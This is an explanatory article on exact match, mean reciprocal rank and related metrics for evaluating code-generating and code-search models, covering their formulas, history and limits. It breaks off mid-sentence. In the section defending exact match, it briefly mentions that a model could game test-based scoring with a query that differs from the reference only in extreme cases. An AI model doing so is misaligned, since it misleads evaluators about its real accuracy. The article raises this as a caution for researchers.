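# Exact Match and Mean Reciprocal Rank as Metrics for Generated Code

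## How exact match and mean reciprocal rank are computed

Exact match (EM) and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) are metrics for systems that write computer code or search for it. Researchers use them to compare these systems, most of which are now language models, on a fixed set of tasks. Each task has a stored answer, called the reference, which is usually code that a human programmer wrote for a real project. EM is the share of tasks on which the system's code is identical to the reference. MRR is for systems that return a list of suggestions, best first, and it depends on how near the top of the list the reference appears. Both metrics are quick to compute because neither requires running any code. This also causes most of their problems, since a program can do the same job as the reference but be written differently.

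Researchers can easily build a typical task by deleting a line from a file in a public project and asking the system to fill the gap. The deleted line is the reference. In *RepoCoder*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 1,600 tasks this way, drawing 200 random lines from each of eight Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They left out comments, repeated lines and anything shorter than five tokens (a token is a small unit of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket). They used only projects from 2022 or later because the models they tested had been trained on code up to 2021 and might have seen the answers in older projects. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) instead cuts each of its 999 statements at a random character, since a programmer may ask for a completion at any point.

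Some systems return one answer, such as a model's completion of a line of code. Others return a ranked list, such as the menu of possible names a code editor shows after the programmer types a dot.

### Scoring a single answer

On one task, EM is 1 if the output and the reference are the same string and 0 if they are not. Over N tasks:

EM = (number of tasks whose output is identical to the reference) / N

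Papers define "identical" differently. *SynMOE* (2026), a paper on efficient ways of adapting code models to new tasks, compares output and reference token by token. *CARET* (2026), a paper on code completion that uses other files in the project, compares only the first generated line that is not a comment. *ComBench* (2026), a collection of real build failures for systems to repair, removes whitespace and comments, then counts a match if the programmer's change contains the entire generated change, which is looser than identity. EM scores computed under different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

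A near miss earns nothing under EM, so papers on code completion usually print a second number beside it, edit similarity (ES):

ES = 1 − Lev(output, reference) / max(length of output, length of reference)

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. ES ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the strings are identical. EM and ES can differ widely. *SynMOE* reports an EM of 42.87% and an average ES of 72.80% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, after fully retraining it to complete lines of Java.

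### Scoring a ranked list

The simplest score for a list is top-k accuracy, which *Pythia* (2019), a paper on a code completion system of that name, defines as

Acc(k) = (number of tasks with the correct answer among the first k candidates) / N

A reference in fifth place and a reference in first place count the same for Acc(5). MRR separates them. The reciprocal rank of a list is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, and MRR is the average over tasks:

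MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

MRR is 0.5 if the correct suggestion always comes second and 0.1 if it always comes tenth, an example from *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code* (2019). The reciprocal rank is undefined for a list without a correct answer, so it is usually set to 0, as *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) specifies for code search.

MRR@k also gives a score of 0 when the correct answer is below position k. *Modeling Programs Hierarchically with Stack-Augmented LSTM* (2020) uses only the top ten suggestions, so a correct answer in eleventh place scores 0 instead of 1/11. *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (2021) sets k to 3, although its menus held an average of 99.5 candidates in one test set and 26.3 in the other. The reference in that paper was the menu item the programmer had picked, as recorded by the editor.

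Many papers call top-k accuracy recall@k. The two are the same when each task has one reference, but they can differ when it has several. *Beyond Retrieval* defines recall@k as the share of all relevant items that appear in the first k places, so a list with one of four relevant snippets in those places has a recall@k of 0.25 and a top-k accuracy of 1.

### Four tasks scored by every metric

The table takes four invented line-completion tasks and gives three candidates for each. EM and ES apply to the first candidate only.

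| Reference | 1st candidate | 2nd candidate | 3rd candidate | EM | ES | In top 3 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return total` | `return total` | `return count` | `return 0` | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| `i += 1` | `i = i + 1` | `i += 1` | `i += 2` | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 1/2 |
| `count = 0` | `count = 1` | `count = -1` | `count = 0` | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 1/3 |
| `break` | `return` | `continue` | `pass` | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
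| **Average** | | | | **0.25** | **0.63** | **0.75** | **0.46** |

The same twelve candidates score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. In the ES column, `i = i + 1` gets 0.44 even though it does the same thing as `i += 1`. Turning one into the other takes five edits, and the longer string has nine characters, so ES is 1 − 5/9. `count = 1` starts the count at the wrong number but scores higher, at 0.89, because only one character is wrong.

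With k = 1, the reciprocal rank is 1 if the first candidate matches the reference and 0 otherwise. EM on the first candidate, top-1 accuracy and MRR@1 are therefore equal, here 0.25, provided that all three use the same rule for a match. MRR@k never falls as k grows. In the table, it rises from 0.25 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 2 and 0.46 at k = 3. If the system had offered `break` as a fourth candidate on the last task, MRR@4 would be 0.52 and MRR@3 would still be 0.46.

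MRR@k is also a weighted average of the top-k accuracies. For k = 3 the weights are

MRR@3 = 1/2 × Acc(1) + 1/6 × Acc(2) + 1/3 × Acc(3)

and with accuracies of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 the sum is again 0.46. It follows that MRR@3 always lies between top-1 and top-3 accuracy, and that half of its weight rests on the first place alone.

### How pass@k differs

The main alternative to comparing text is to run the program against tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) did this for Codex, an early OpenAI code model. The test set, HumanEval, has 164 small Python problems written by hand, averaging 7.7 tests each. The paper's metric, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests.

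One could draw k programs for each problem and see whether any passes, but the result swings a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c programs that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no working program.

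Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating each program as an independent draw with a 30% chance of success would instead give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, but Chen and colleagues proved that this method is biased. Their combination-based estimator is still in use, for example as the primary metric in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on generating code in several programming languages.

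The pass@k formula does not depend on the order of the programs, but reciprocal rank does. Suppose a list of ten programs contains three that pass, and any program that passes counts as correct. The reciprocal rank is 1 if those three come first and 1/8 if they come last, while pass@5 is 0.92 in both cases.

Order matters to someone who will look at only one suggestion. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes a user who already has the tests and can use them to pick the working program out of the k. A programmer who wants a line finished has no such tests. Chen and colleagues generated 100 samples per problem with a further-trained version of Codex. At least one sample passed on 77.5% of problems, but when they submitted only the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. Generating a single sample per problem solved 37.7%. Closing the 33-point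 gap between the first two results would require the tests or a better way of ranking the samples.

### Where the two metrics came from

MRR was used to score search systems before it was used on code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long series of public tests for search systems. NIST's *TREC-5 “Confusion” Track* describes an early test in which systems searched the 1994 Federal Register for a single target document, once in clean text and twice in scanned copies with error rates of about 5% and 20%. Systems were scored by the mean reciprocal rank of the target.

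The question-answering track at TREC-8 in 1999 then used the metric to score systems. NIST's *Overview* describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of question answering without a fixed subject area. According to NIST's *Question Answering Track*, systems returned up to five ranked answers to each of 200 factual questions, with each answer limited to 50 or 250 bytes.

The organisers listed the score's strengths and weaknesses on a NIST slide, *Reciprocal Rank*. They wrote that it handles questions nobody answered and that it "averages well", though others have since disputed the latter. They also noted that a question's score can take only six values, which with five answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0. A system got no credit for a second correct answer or for recognising that it did not know the answer.

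Another slide, NIST's *Known Item Search Evaluation*, covers searches for one particular item, as in most code completion tests. It notes that the measure's sensitivity depends on the length of the list. The organisers also reported how often the target came first and how often it was missing, which an average of reciprocal ranks does not show separately.

Researchers began using EM on code when they tried to translate English descriptions into programs. *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2016) used cards from two trading card games, Magic the Gathering and Hearthstone, for which volunteers had written open-source versions. The text on each card was the description, and the code that implements the card was the reference. The paper also tested its system on single lines of Python, each paired with a description. The system's output matched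 the reference for 4.8% of the Magic cards, 4.5% of the Hearthstone cards (three of the 66 in the test set) and 62.3% of the Python lines. Length probably explains much of the gap between the cards and the Python lines, since a Magic card takes 1,080 characters of code on average and a Hearthstone card 352.

Ling and colleagues justified exact match (EM) on the grounds that it gives users an idea of how many outputs need no further editing. They also conceded that code can be correct without matching the reference. Researchers working on database queries had already avoided this problem by running the queries and comparing the results. But many of the game cards that Ling and colleagues generated code for have random or conditional effects, so running a card's code once does not show whether it is correct.

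Later work kept the metric partly so that results could be compared with earlier ones. *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* (2017) scored the same Hearthstone cards by EM "for direct comparison" with the earlier results. A survey table in *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists nine code-generation papers from 2016 to 2020. Seven of them reported accuracy, mostly alongside BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Evtikhiev and Sokolov add that accuracy was rarely the primary metric because it was too strict. In *Evaluation*, from a course at Carnegie Mellon University, Fried (2025) says that until around 2021 most test snippets were short and researchers scored them by BLEU or exact match, and that with HumanEval they switched to running the code.

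### Where researchers still report them

EM is still widely used for line completion. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists EM and edit similarity as the two metrics for the line-completion task of the CodeXGLUE benchmark. *CARET*, from late 2026, uses the same two metrics, with EM as the primary one.

In code repair, a match with the programmer's own fix often serves as a first filter. *PracRepair* (2026) accepted any patch that matched the fix and judged the others by hand. A second check like this is necessary because exact matching misses copies of the fix that differ only in local names or annotations, such as those described in *Decided or Open?* (2026).

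For database queries, exact match is usually looser than string identity. A widely used version splits the generated and reference queries into clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of conditions doesn't matter, as *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) explains. This is called exact set match, though many papers label it EM. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) reports it alongside execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the same result as the reference query.

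MRR is used for tasks whose output is a ranked list, such as token completion, where the system ranks the names that could come next. In *TreeRanker*, Cipollone, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) worked with menus averaging about 60 candidates. They consider MRR and recall@5 the most relevant scores because programmers rarely look past the first few entries.

The other is code search, where a query in plain English should return the right function. *ArkTS-CodeSearch* (2026) ranks its entire test set for every query and reports MRR with recall@k. *SynMOE* uses MRR for search and EM for line completion. Much of this work relies on CodeSearchNet, which pairs each query with exactly one snippet. *XSearch* (2026) also tests on CoSQA+, where a query has several correct snippets, and uses a variant of MRR there called mean multi-choice reciprocal rank.

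## What the definition of exact match guarantees and what it does not

If a system's output is identical to a correct reference, the output is correct too. The reverse does not hold, since `i = i + 1` is as good as `i += 1`. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, set this out as a chain of implications for queries in SQL, the standard database language:

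identical to the reference ⇒ equivalent to the reference ⇒ passes a suite of tests ⇒ passes one test

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. A test runs both queries on one database, and a query passes if its result agrees with the reference's. A query identical to the reference is equivalent to it, and an equivalent query passes every test. The same holds for ordinary programs, with inputs in place of databases.

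Because of this chain, EM and the test pass rate are lower and upper bounds on the share of answers that are equivalent to the reference. If a system has an EM of 30% and passes the tests on 55% of tasks, that share is between 30% and 55%. EM can only underestimate it, because its errors are false negatives (correct answers marked wrong), while testing can only overestimate it, because its errors are false positives (wrong answers marked correct). One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is a query for people aged 34 or over whose names contain "Alice". Changing `>=` to `>` makes the query wrong, but a test detects the error only if its database includes an Alice who is exactly 34.

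### The conditions behind the guarantee

EM is a lower bound only if the references are correct, and some are not. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, examined Spider, a popular collection of questions with reference queries. In its test set, 25 reference queries returned an empty result, and 21 of those were wrong. Another reference sorts books by sales to find the top five, but the database stores the sales figures as text, so 9 ranks above 10. A system that repeats this mistake is marked correct. Renggli and colleagues expect that systems will usually avoid the mistake and be marked wrong.

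The comparison must also cover the whole output. *Code2LoRA* (2026), a paper on adapting a code model to individual projects, keeps only the first line of the output and may cut that line at the first comma or after the first token. Under such a rule, `total + 1` could count as a match for `total`. Similarly, Spider's version of exact set match ignores which table a column comes from.

Testing gives an upper bound on correctness only if the tests accept every answer that the task allows. Many questions allow more than one correct answer, and these need not be equivalent. For "What ages do people have?", Renggli and colleagues list one query that repeats an age shared by several people and another that gives each age once. A test based on one of these would reject the other. Zhong and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a database of basketball results has a column for whether team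 A won. A query that checks this column should give the same result as one that checks whether A scored more points. But a randomly generated test database may contain a game that A lost despite scoring more, and on that database the two queries would return different results.

Equivalence depends on which inputs the task allows. In Python, `max(xs)` and `sorted(xs)[-1]` both return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers. On an empty list both fail, but the first raises a `ValueError` and the second an `IndexError`. If the specification rules out empty lists, the two are equivalent. If the surrounding code catches a `ValueError` and continues, replacing the first with the second will make the program crash on an empty list. Sorting a long list also takes longer than scanning it once, but the usual definition of equivalence ignores speed.

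Database queries often depend on such assumptions. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) describes a system that tries to prove two SQL queries equivalent under assumptions the user states. In one example, the total in a table of orders is always the quantity times the price. A query that reads the total is then equivalent to one that multiplies the quantity by the price, but the two are not equivalent if someone has entered a wrong total.

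### Why no program can decide equivalence

An ideal metric would report whether the output and the reference are equivalent, but no program can do this for every pair. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether what they compute has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

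The argument is short when the reference is a function that squares a number. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and build this function:

```
def t(n):
    a(i)
    return n * n
```

If `a` eventually stops on input `i`, `t` then returns the square of `n` and is equivalent to the reference. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

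This argument does not carry over directly to basic SQL queries, because they always finish. Their equivalence is hard to check because there are infinitely many possible databases. *On the automated verification of web applications with embedded SQL* (2016) combines two older theorems. Codd's theorem shows that the core of SQL can express the same things as first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order formula is true of anything in some finite database. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether two SQL queries are equivalent, as *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025) notes. An equivalence checker could compare any query with one written to return nothing, which would reveal whether the query ever finds anything and so solve Trakhtenbrot's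 problem.

A program could still test two such queries on larger and larger databases, and it would eventually find a difference if there was one. But if the queries are equivalent, the search never ends.

Equivalence is decidable for some restricted kinds of query. *HoTTSQL* (2016) gives the example of queries that only join tables and apply conditions linked by "and", with limited use of "not". It adds that most of the rewriting rules databases use to speed up queries need features outside the decidable classes.

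So any metric that gives a yes-or-no result for every pair must be wrong on some pairs, though its designers can choose whether it errs toward false positives or false negatives. In SQL scoring, Renggli and colleagues find that methods that compare the text of two queries by rules mostly produce false negatives, because the rules are incomplete, while methods that run the queries mostly produce false positives.

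Some metrics, such as a language model's judgment of whether two programs are equivalent, err in both directions, so their scores are neither lower nor upper bounds. How similar the programs look may mislead the model. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) gave models pairs of similar programs in which one contained a subtle error, and some models were right less than half the time because they tended to call the pair equivalent.

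A checker can also be inconclusive. Gadgil and colleagues' system searches for both a proof that two queries are equivalent and a database on which their results differ, but sometimes finds neither. Counting only the proved pairs as correct would give a tighter lower bound than EM.

### Exact match as accuracy times match rate

Suppose the references are correct and the comparison covers the full text. Every match is then a correct answer, and EM splits into two factors:

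EM = accuracy × match rate

If a system answers C of N tasks correctly, and M of those correct answers are identical to the reference, then its accuracy is C/N and its match rate is M/C. Exact match (EM) is M/N, which equals accuracy times match rate (C/N × M/C).

The second factor can reverse a ranking. Take two systems and 100 tasks:

| | Correct answers | Match rate | Identical to the reference | EM |
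|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 40% | 28 | 28% |
| System B | 60 | 60% | 36 | 36% |

System A solves ten more tasks than system B, but B scores eight points higher on exact match because its code is closer in style to the references. Such reversals also occur among real systems that write database queries.

EM ranks the more accurate system first only if

match rate of A / match rate of B > accuracy of B / accuracy of A

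Here the right-hand side is 60/70, or about 0.86, so A would need a match rate above 51.4% to score higher on EM. The closer the two systems are in accuracy, the smaller the difference in match rate needed to reverse their ranking. If A solved 61 tasks instead of 70, it would need a match rate above 59.0%, and a difference of one percentage point in match rate due to style would be enough to put the wrong system first. EM is therefore least reliable for comparing strong systems that solve nearly the same share of tasks.

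Exact match is guaranteed to rank two systems in the right order of accuracy if their correct outputs match the references at equal rates. Equal rates are plausible for two versions of one model that differ only in, say, how much of the project each can read. They are less plausible when one system has trained on code from the same projects as the references, since it may have picked up the projects' coding conventions as well as become more accurate. Leaked test answers raise both accuracy and the match rate, because a system that has memorised the references matches them every time.

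If system A's EM is higher than the share of tasks on which system B passes the tests, A must be more accurate than B, whatever their match rates. This is because A's accuracy is at least its EM and B's accuracy is at most its pass rate, provided the conditions for both bounds hold.

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had language models write queries for Joern, a tool that searches source code for patterns such as unsafe uses of user input. On 20 tasks with three attempts each, queries written by a 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen returned the right results 43.3% of the time but were identical to the reference only 26.7% of the time. This gives a match rate of about 62%.

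In a second set-up, the model only filled in a form, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. These queries returned the right results 58.3% of the time. Narasimhan reports a smaller gap between EM and accuracy in this set-up, because the code always writes a given request the same way. The form therefore raised EM as well as accuracy, and EM would overstate the improvement.

### Why longer and freer code matches less often

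A correct program involves many choices that do not affect what it does, such as the name of a variable or whether to use a loop or a built-in function. Suppose a system matches the reference on each choice with probability p, independently of the others. With L choices, the exact match rate is p to the power L. For p = 0.9, it is 90% with one choice, 59% with five, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. If the style is freer and p is 0.7, it is 17% with five choices. Real choices are not independent, because a programmer who likes short names will use them throughout, but the match rate should still fall as code gets longer.

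EM scores in *Code2LoRA* fit this pattern. The task was to complete an assertion, a line in a Python test that states what a piece of code should return. On projects absent from the training data, the unadapted model scored 61.9% on answers shorter than three characters and 18.3% on answers of 20 characters or more. The other methods in the paper also scored far lower on the longest answers. Longer answers are also harder to get right, and these figures do not separate the two factors.

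The rule for a match can change the ranking as well. *Code2LoRA* reports scores both with its usual cutting of the output and under strict string identity:

| Method | EM after cutting | Strict EM |
|---|---|---|
| *Code2LoRA*'s own method | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Full retraining of the model | 51.4% | 14.8% |
| One small add-on trained for all projects | 47.4% | 7.5% |
| Unadapted model | 45.7% | 44.4% |

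The two retrained models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. In the paper's figures, the unadapted model moves from last place to second when the rule changes, although the paper says that the ranking is the same under both rules. Which rule is fairer depends on how the output is used. An editor that inserts only the first line can discard the extra text, but a programmer who receives the whole output has to delete it.

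### Loosening the comparison

An obvious remedy for false negatives is to normalise the output and the reference, which means rewriting both in a standard form before comparing them. Normalisation can be light or extensive, and each row of the table adds a step to the rows above it.

| Step | Example of a pair that now matches | Where false positives can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the whitespace | `x = 1` with and without a trailing space | Indentation in Python, spaces inside strings |
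| Compare tokens | `x=1` and `x = 1` | Almost nowhere, if the tokens record indentation |
| Compare syntax trees | `(a + b)` and `a + b` | Almost nowhere |
| Rename variables | The same loop with `i` or `j` as its counter | Names that other code relies on |
| Apply rewrite rules | `a > b` and `b < a` | Rules that hold only for some kinds of value |
| Search for a proof | A stored total and `qty * price` | False assumptions about the data or the language |

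The first three steps can remove false negatives at little risk if the programmer handles whitespace carefully. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which statements belong together (Python documentation, *2.1.7 Indentation*). A line that prints a total runs once per item if it is indented under a loop, and once in total if it is not. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023) removed all spaces and line breaks from code in Jupyter notebooks before comparing it, which would make those two programs identical. This does little harm in a study of copying, but it would be a mistake in a test of correctness. *Code2LoRA* makes a milder change, collapsing runs of spaces into one, but this can still make two different strings match. Strings made up 18% of its answers.

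A syntax tree represents a program's structure without details such as redundant brackets. Two pieces of code with the same tree behave the same way when put in the same place in a program. But code that behaves the same way can have different trees, as with `if (a > b)` and `if (b < a)`, an example from *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025).

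Renaming variables before comparison creates a serious risk of false matches. The usual method numbers names in order of appearance, so `return total` becomes `return v0`. This is safe for names that exist only inside the code being compared, but in line completion the names usually come from earlier in the file. `return total` and `return count` would both become `return v0`, and `return a - b` would match `return b - a`.

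Renaming causes a similar problem with the parameters of whole functions. `def diff(a, b): return a - b` and `def diff(b, a): return b - a` look the same after renaming, and both return 2 for the call `diff(5, 3)`. But for `diff(a=5, b=3)`, the first returns 2 and the second returns −2. For this reason, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) did not rename parameters when they renamed variables to test code models in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*.

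Other researchers make different choices about which names to replace. *Deduplicating and Ranking Solution Programs for Suggesting Reference Solutions* (2023) replaces the names of functions and classes as well as variables. *Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (2026), a paper on training models to repair code, renames only local names and keeps the name that other code uses to call the program. For two of its test sets, it handles only functions without certain features, such as nested functions that reuse a name from outside. Excluding difficult cases in this way avoids false positives but causes some false negatives.

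Rewrite rules let more programs match. *SCOPE* (2025) translates steps of mathematical reasoning into code to find duplicates. It sorts the operands of operations such as multiplication and works out constant expressions in advance. Combined with renaming, these rules make `x = 5 * 3` and `result = 3 * 5` match. Sorting is safe for multiplying numbers but not always for `+`, which in Python also joins strings, so `"a" + "b"` is not the same as `"b" + "a"`.

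Hooda and colleagues used another rule that replaces `>` with `<=` in a condition and swaps the two branches. This preserves the program's behavior for integers, but not if one of the values is NaN, the special value for an undefined number. Both comparisons are then false, so the two versions take different branches. They also ran their rewritten programs against tests, which guards against such cases.

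A proof that two queries are equivalent depends on its assumptions. Gadgil and colleagues treat a query's result as a set, so a query that returns duplicate rows counts as equivalent to one that removes them. They also treat decimal numbers as exact fractions, so `(a + b) + c` always equals `a + (b + c)`, whereas on a computer the two can differ in the last digit.

Once false positives are possible, the formula needs another term:

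score = accuracy × match rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the metric marks correct. Suppose normalisation raises a system's match rate to 80% but lets through 5% of its wrong answers. If the system's accuracy is 60%, its score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%. This is probably closer to the true accuracy than a strict EM score would be, but a normalised score is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on accuracy.

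No set of normalisation rules makes all correct programs identical. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) shows five solutions to one small Python exercise. The first two become identical after simple changes such as renaming. The third looks more like the first than the second does, but these changes do not make it identical to the first. The fourth uses a loop, and the fifth is a dense single line. With the first solution as the reference, exact match after normalisation would accept only one of the other four.

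### The case for exact match

Critics of EM usually propose a score for partial similarity instead. The paper on vulnerability repair calls EM unreliable and uses CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording with similarity between syntax trees. CodeBLEU gives some credit to a correct repair that is worded differently from the reference, but also to a wrong repair that resembles it. If the references are correct, an EM of 20% implies that at least 20% of the repairs work, while a CodeBLEU score of 60 does not imply that any do.

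EM also takes little computation. Zhong and colleagues needed about a week on 16 processors to build their test databases for 1,034 questions, and running the reference queries on all of them took 75 minutes on one processor. Comparing 1,034 pairs of strings takes a fraction of a second. EM also gives the same result on every machine, whereas a test can time out on a slow computer or fail because of a different library version. And EM doesn't require running the code, which helps because many completion tasks come from projects that are hard to install, or from files that cannot run until the programmer has finished them.

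Tests can be gamed in a way that EM cannot. Zhong and colleagues point out that one can always write a query that differs from the reference only in extreme cases and so passes their tests. They had not seen a model do this, but warned that this would need rechecking once researchers began to optimise for the metric. Identical code also has the same speed and readability as the reference, which a passing test does not ensure. One of the most common differences Zhong and colleagues found was a correct query that ran more slowly because it joined an unnecessary table.

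EM works best where nearly every correct answer takes the same form, because nearly every correct answer then matches the reference and EM is close to accuracy. In *Code2LoRA*, some assertions expect the value `None`, which programmers almost always write the same way. The paper's method scored 96.9% on these and 32.0% on assertions that expect a function call. The 96.9% is probably close to the method's accuracy, but the 32.0% could be low because of wrong answers or because of correct calls written in a different form, and EM alone cannot distinguish between them.

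## What the arithmetic of reciprocal rank rewards

Reciprocal rank gives a system partial credit when the reference appears below first place. The size of that credit determines how much a system gains from improving one part of its lists rather than another, and therefore which of two systems scores higher.

### Mean reciprocal rank as a weighted average

The weights given earlier for MRR@3 follow from a rule that holds for any cutoff K. Suppose the reference is in place r of a list, and only the first K places count. Its reciprocal rank is then a sum of steps in which everything but the first term cancels:

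1/r = (1/r − 1/(r+1)) + (1/(r+1) − 1/(r+2)) + … + (1/(K−1) − 1/K) + 1/K

When the reference moves from place k to place k+1, its reciprocal rank falls by 1/(k(k+1)). If only the top K candidates count, moving from place K to off the list lowers the score by 1/K, to zero. With K = 5, a reference in third place scores 1/3, which is the sum of the drops from third to fourth place (1/12), from fourth to fifth (1/20), and from fifth to off the list (1/5).

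A list earns the step for k only if the reference is among its first k places. The share of tasks on which this happens is Acc(k), so averaging over tasks gives

MRR@K = Acc(1)/(1×2) + Acc(2)/(2×3) + … + Acc(K−1)/((K−1)×K) + Acc(K)/K

The weights add up to 1:

| Cutoff | Acc(1) | Acc(2) | Acc(3) | Acc(4) | Acc(5) | Acc(6) to Acc(9) | Acc(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | | | | |
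| K = 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | | |
| K = 10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 in total | 0.10 |

The weights can be read as a description of how many suggestions users look at. Suppose half of users look only at the first suggestion, a sixth look at the first two, a twelfth look at the first three, and so on, with the rest looking at all K. MRR@K is then the chance that a randomly chosen user sees the reference on a randomly chosen task. With K = 10, these users look at 2.9 suggestions on average.

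Moving the reference from second place to first adds 0.5 to a task's score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds 1/90, or about 0.01. A change that lifts the reference from second to first on one task and drops it from ninth to tenth on 45 others leaves MRR the same. That may be a fair trade for programmers who rarely look past the first few suggestions. For a tool that runs all ten candidates through a test suite, neither move matters, because the tests will identify the working program at any rank.

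### An MRR of 0.5 does not mean an average rank of 2

Two papers on recommendation tools for programmers treat MRR as the inverse of the average rank, stating that MRR is 0.5 if the correct suggestion appears at rank 2 on average. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (Weyssow, Sahraoui and colleagues, 2020) ranks the functions a Java programmer might call next. *Recommending Metamodel Concepts during Modeling Activities with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Weyssow, Sahraoui and Syriani, 2021) suggests names for the parts of metamodels, which define the concepts available to people designing software.

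If the reference is at rank 2 on every task, the average rank is 2 and MRR is 0.5. Ranks of 1 and 3 on two tasks also average 2, but their MRR is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67. If the reference comes first on 99 tasks and 101st on one, the average rank is again 2 and MRR is 0.99.

The harmonic mean rank is the number of tasks divided by the sum of their reciprocal ranks, and MRR is its inverse. An MRR of 0.5 therefore means a harmonic mean rank of 2. The harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the average rank is at least 2 and can be much higher. If the reference comes first on half the tasks and hundredth on the rest, MRR is 0.505 and the average rank is 50.5. If the reference is missing from some lists, the average rank is undefined unless the evaluator assigns a rank to missing references.

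The mistake affected the papers' conclusions. In the function-call experiments, MRR was 0.57 on the clojure project and 0.56 on twitter4j. Weyssow and colleagues concluded that the right call ranked between first and second on average. But their lists held at most ten suggestions, and 27% of the clojure lists didn't include the right call. Even if it came first in all the other lists, and each missing call counted as eleventh, the average rank would be 3.7.

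In the metamodel experiments, MRR@5 for class names was 0.42. The correct name was first on 39.8% of tasks, second to fifth on 5.7%, and outside the top five on 54.5%. Few lists therefore had the correct name in second or third place, the typical position suggested by the inverse of 0.42, which is about 2.4. Weyssow and colleagues inferred that most of the correct names were among the first three candidates, which is true but understates how often they came first. When the top five included the correct name, it was first about 87% of the time.

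### Different systems with the same MRR

Three invented systems show how much a single MRR can hide:

| Position of the reference | Top-1 accuracy | Top-2 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | MRR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always second | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| First on half the tasks, missing on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| First on 40%, third on 30%, missing on 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 0.50 |

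In an editor that shows one suggestion in grey text after the cursor, the first system would never show the reference, and the second would show it half the time. In an editor with a drop-down menu, the first system would always have the reference one keystroke away, while with the second the programmer would often have to type the line. Which system is better depends on the editor, but their MRR is the same in both cases.

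Top-1 and top-K accuracy reported beside MRR would separate the three systems. For K = 3, these numbers also determine top-2 accuracy, because the weighted average has only one unknown left:

Acc(2) = 6 × (MRR@3 − Acc(1)/2 − Acc(3)/3)

For the third system this gives 6 × (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.233), or 40%.

Without top-1 accuracy, a reader can only work out a range for it. If a list contains the reference but not in first place, its reciprocal rank is between 1/K and 1/2, so

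Acc(1) + (Acc(K) − Acc(1))/K ≤ MRR@K ≤ Acc(1) + (Acc(K) − Acc(1))/2

MRR differed by only 0.01 between clojure and twitter4j, but recall@10 was 72.9% on clojure and 86.7% on twitter4j. Given these figures, the right call could have come first on roughly 41% to 55% of tasks in clojure and 25% to 53% in twitter4j. Because these ranges overlap, a reader cannot tell on which project the first suggestion was right more often.

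MRR and recall can also rank two systems in opposite orders. On a small Android project with 675 calls, Weyssow and colleagues' model had the higher MRR (0.41 against 0.34), but a simpler model that kept a record of the project's own code had the higher recall@10 (71.6% against 66.4%). The simpler model got the right call into its top ten more often but tended to place it lower in the list.

### How a single reference distorts a ranked list

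Suppose the reference is `i += 1` and a system offers these candidates:

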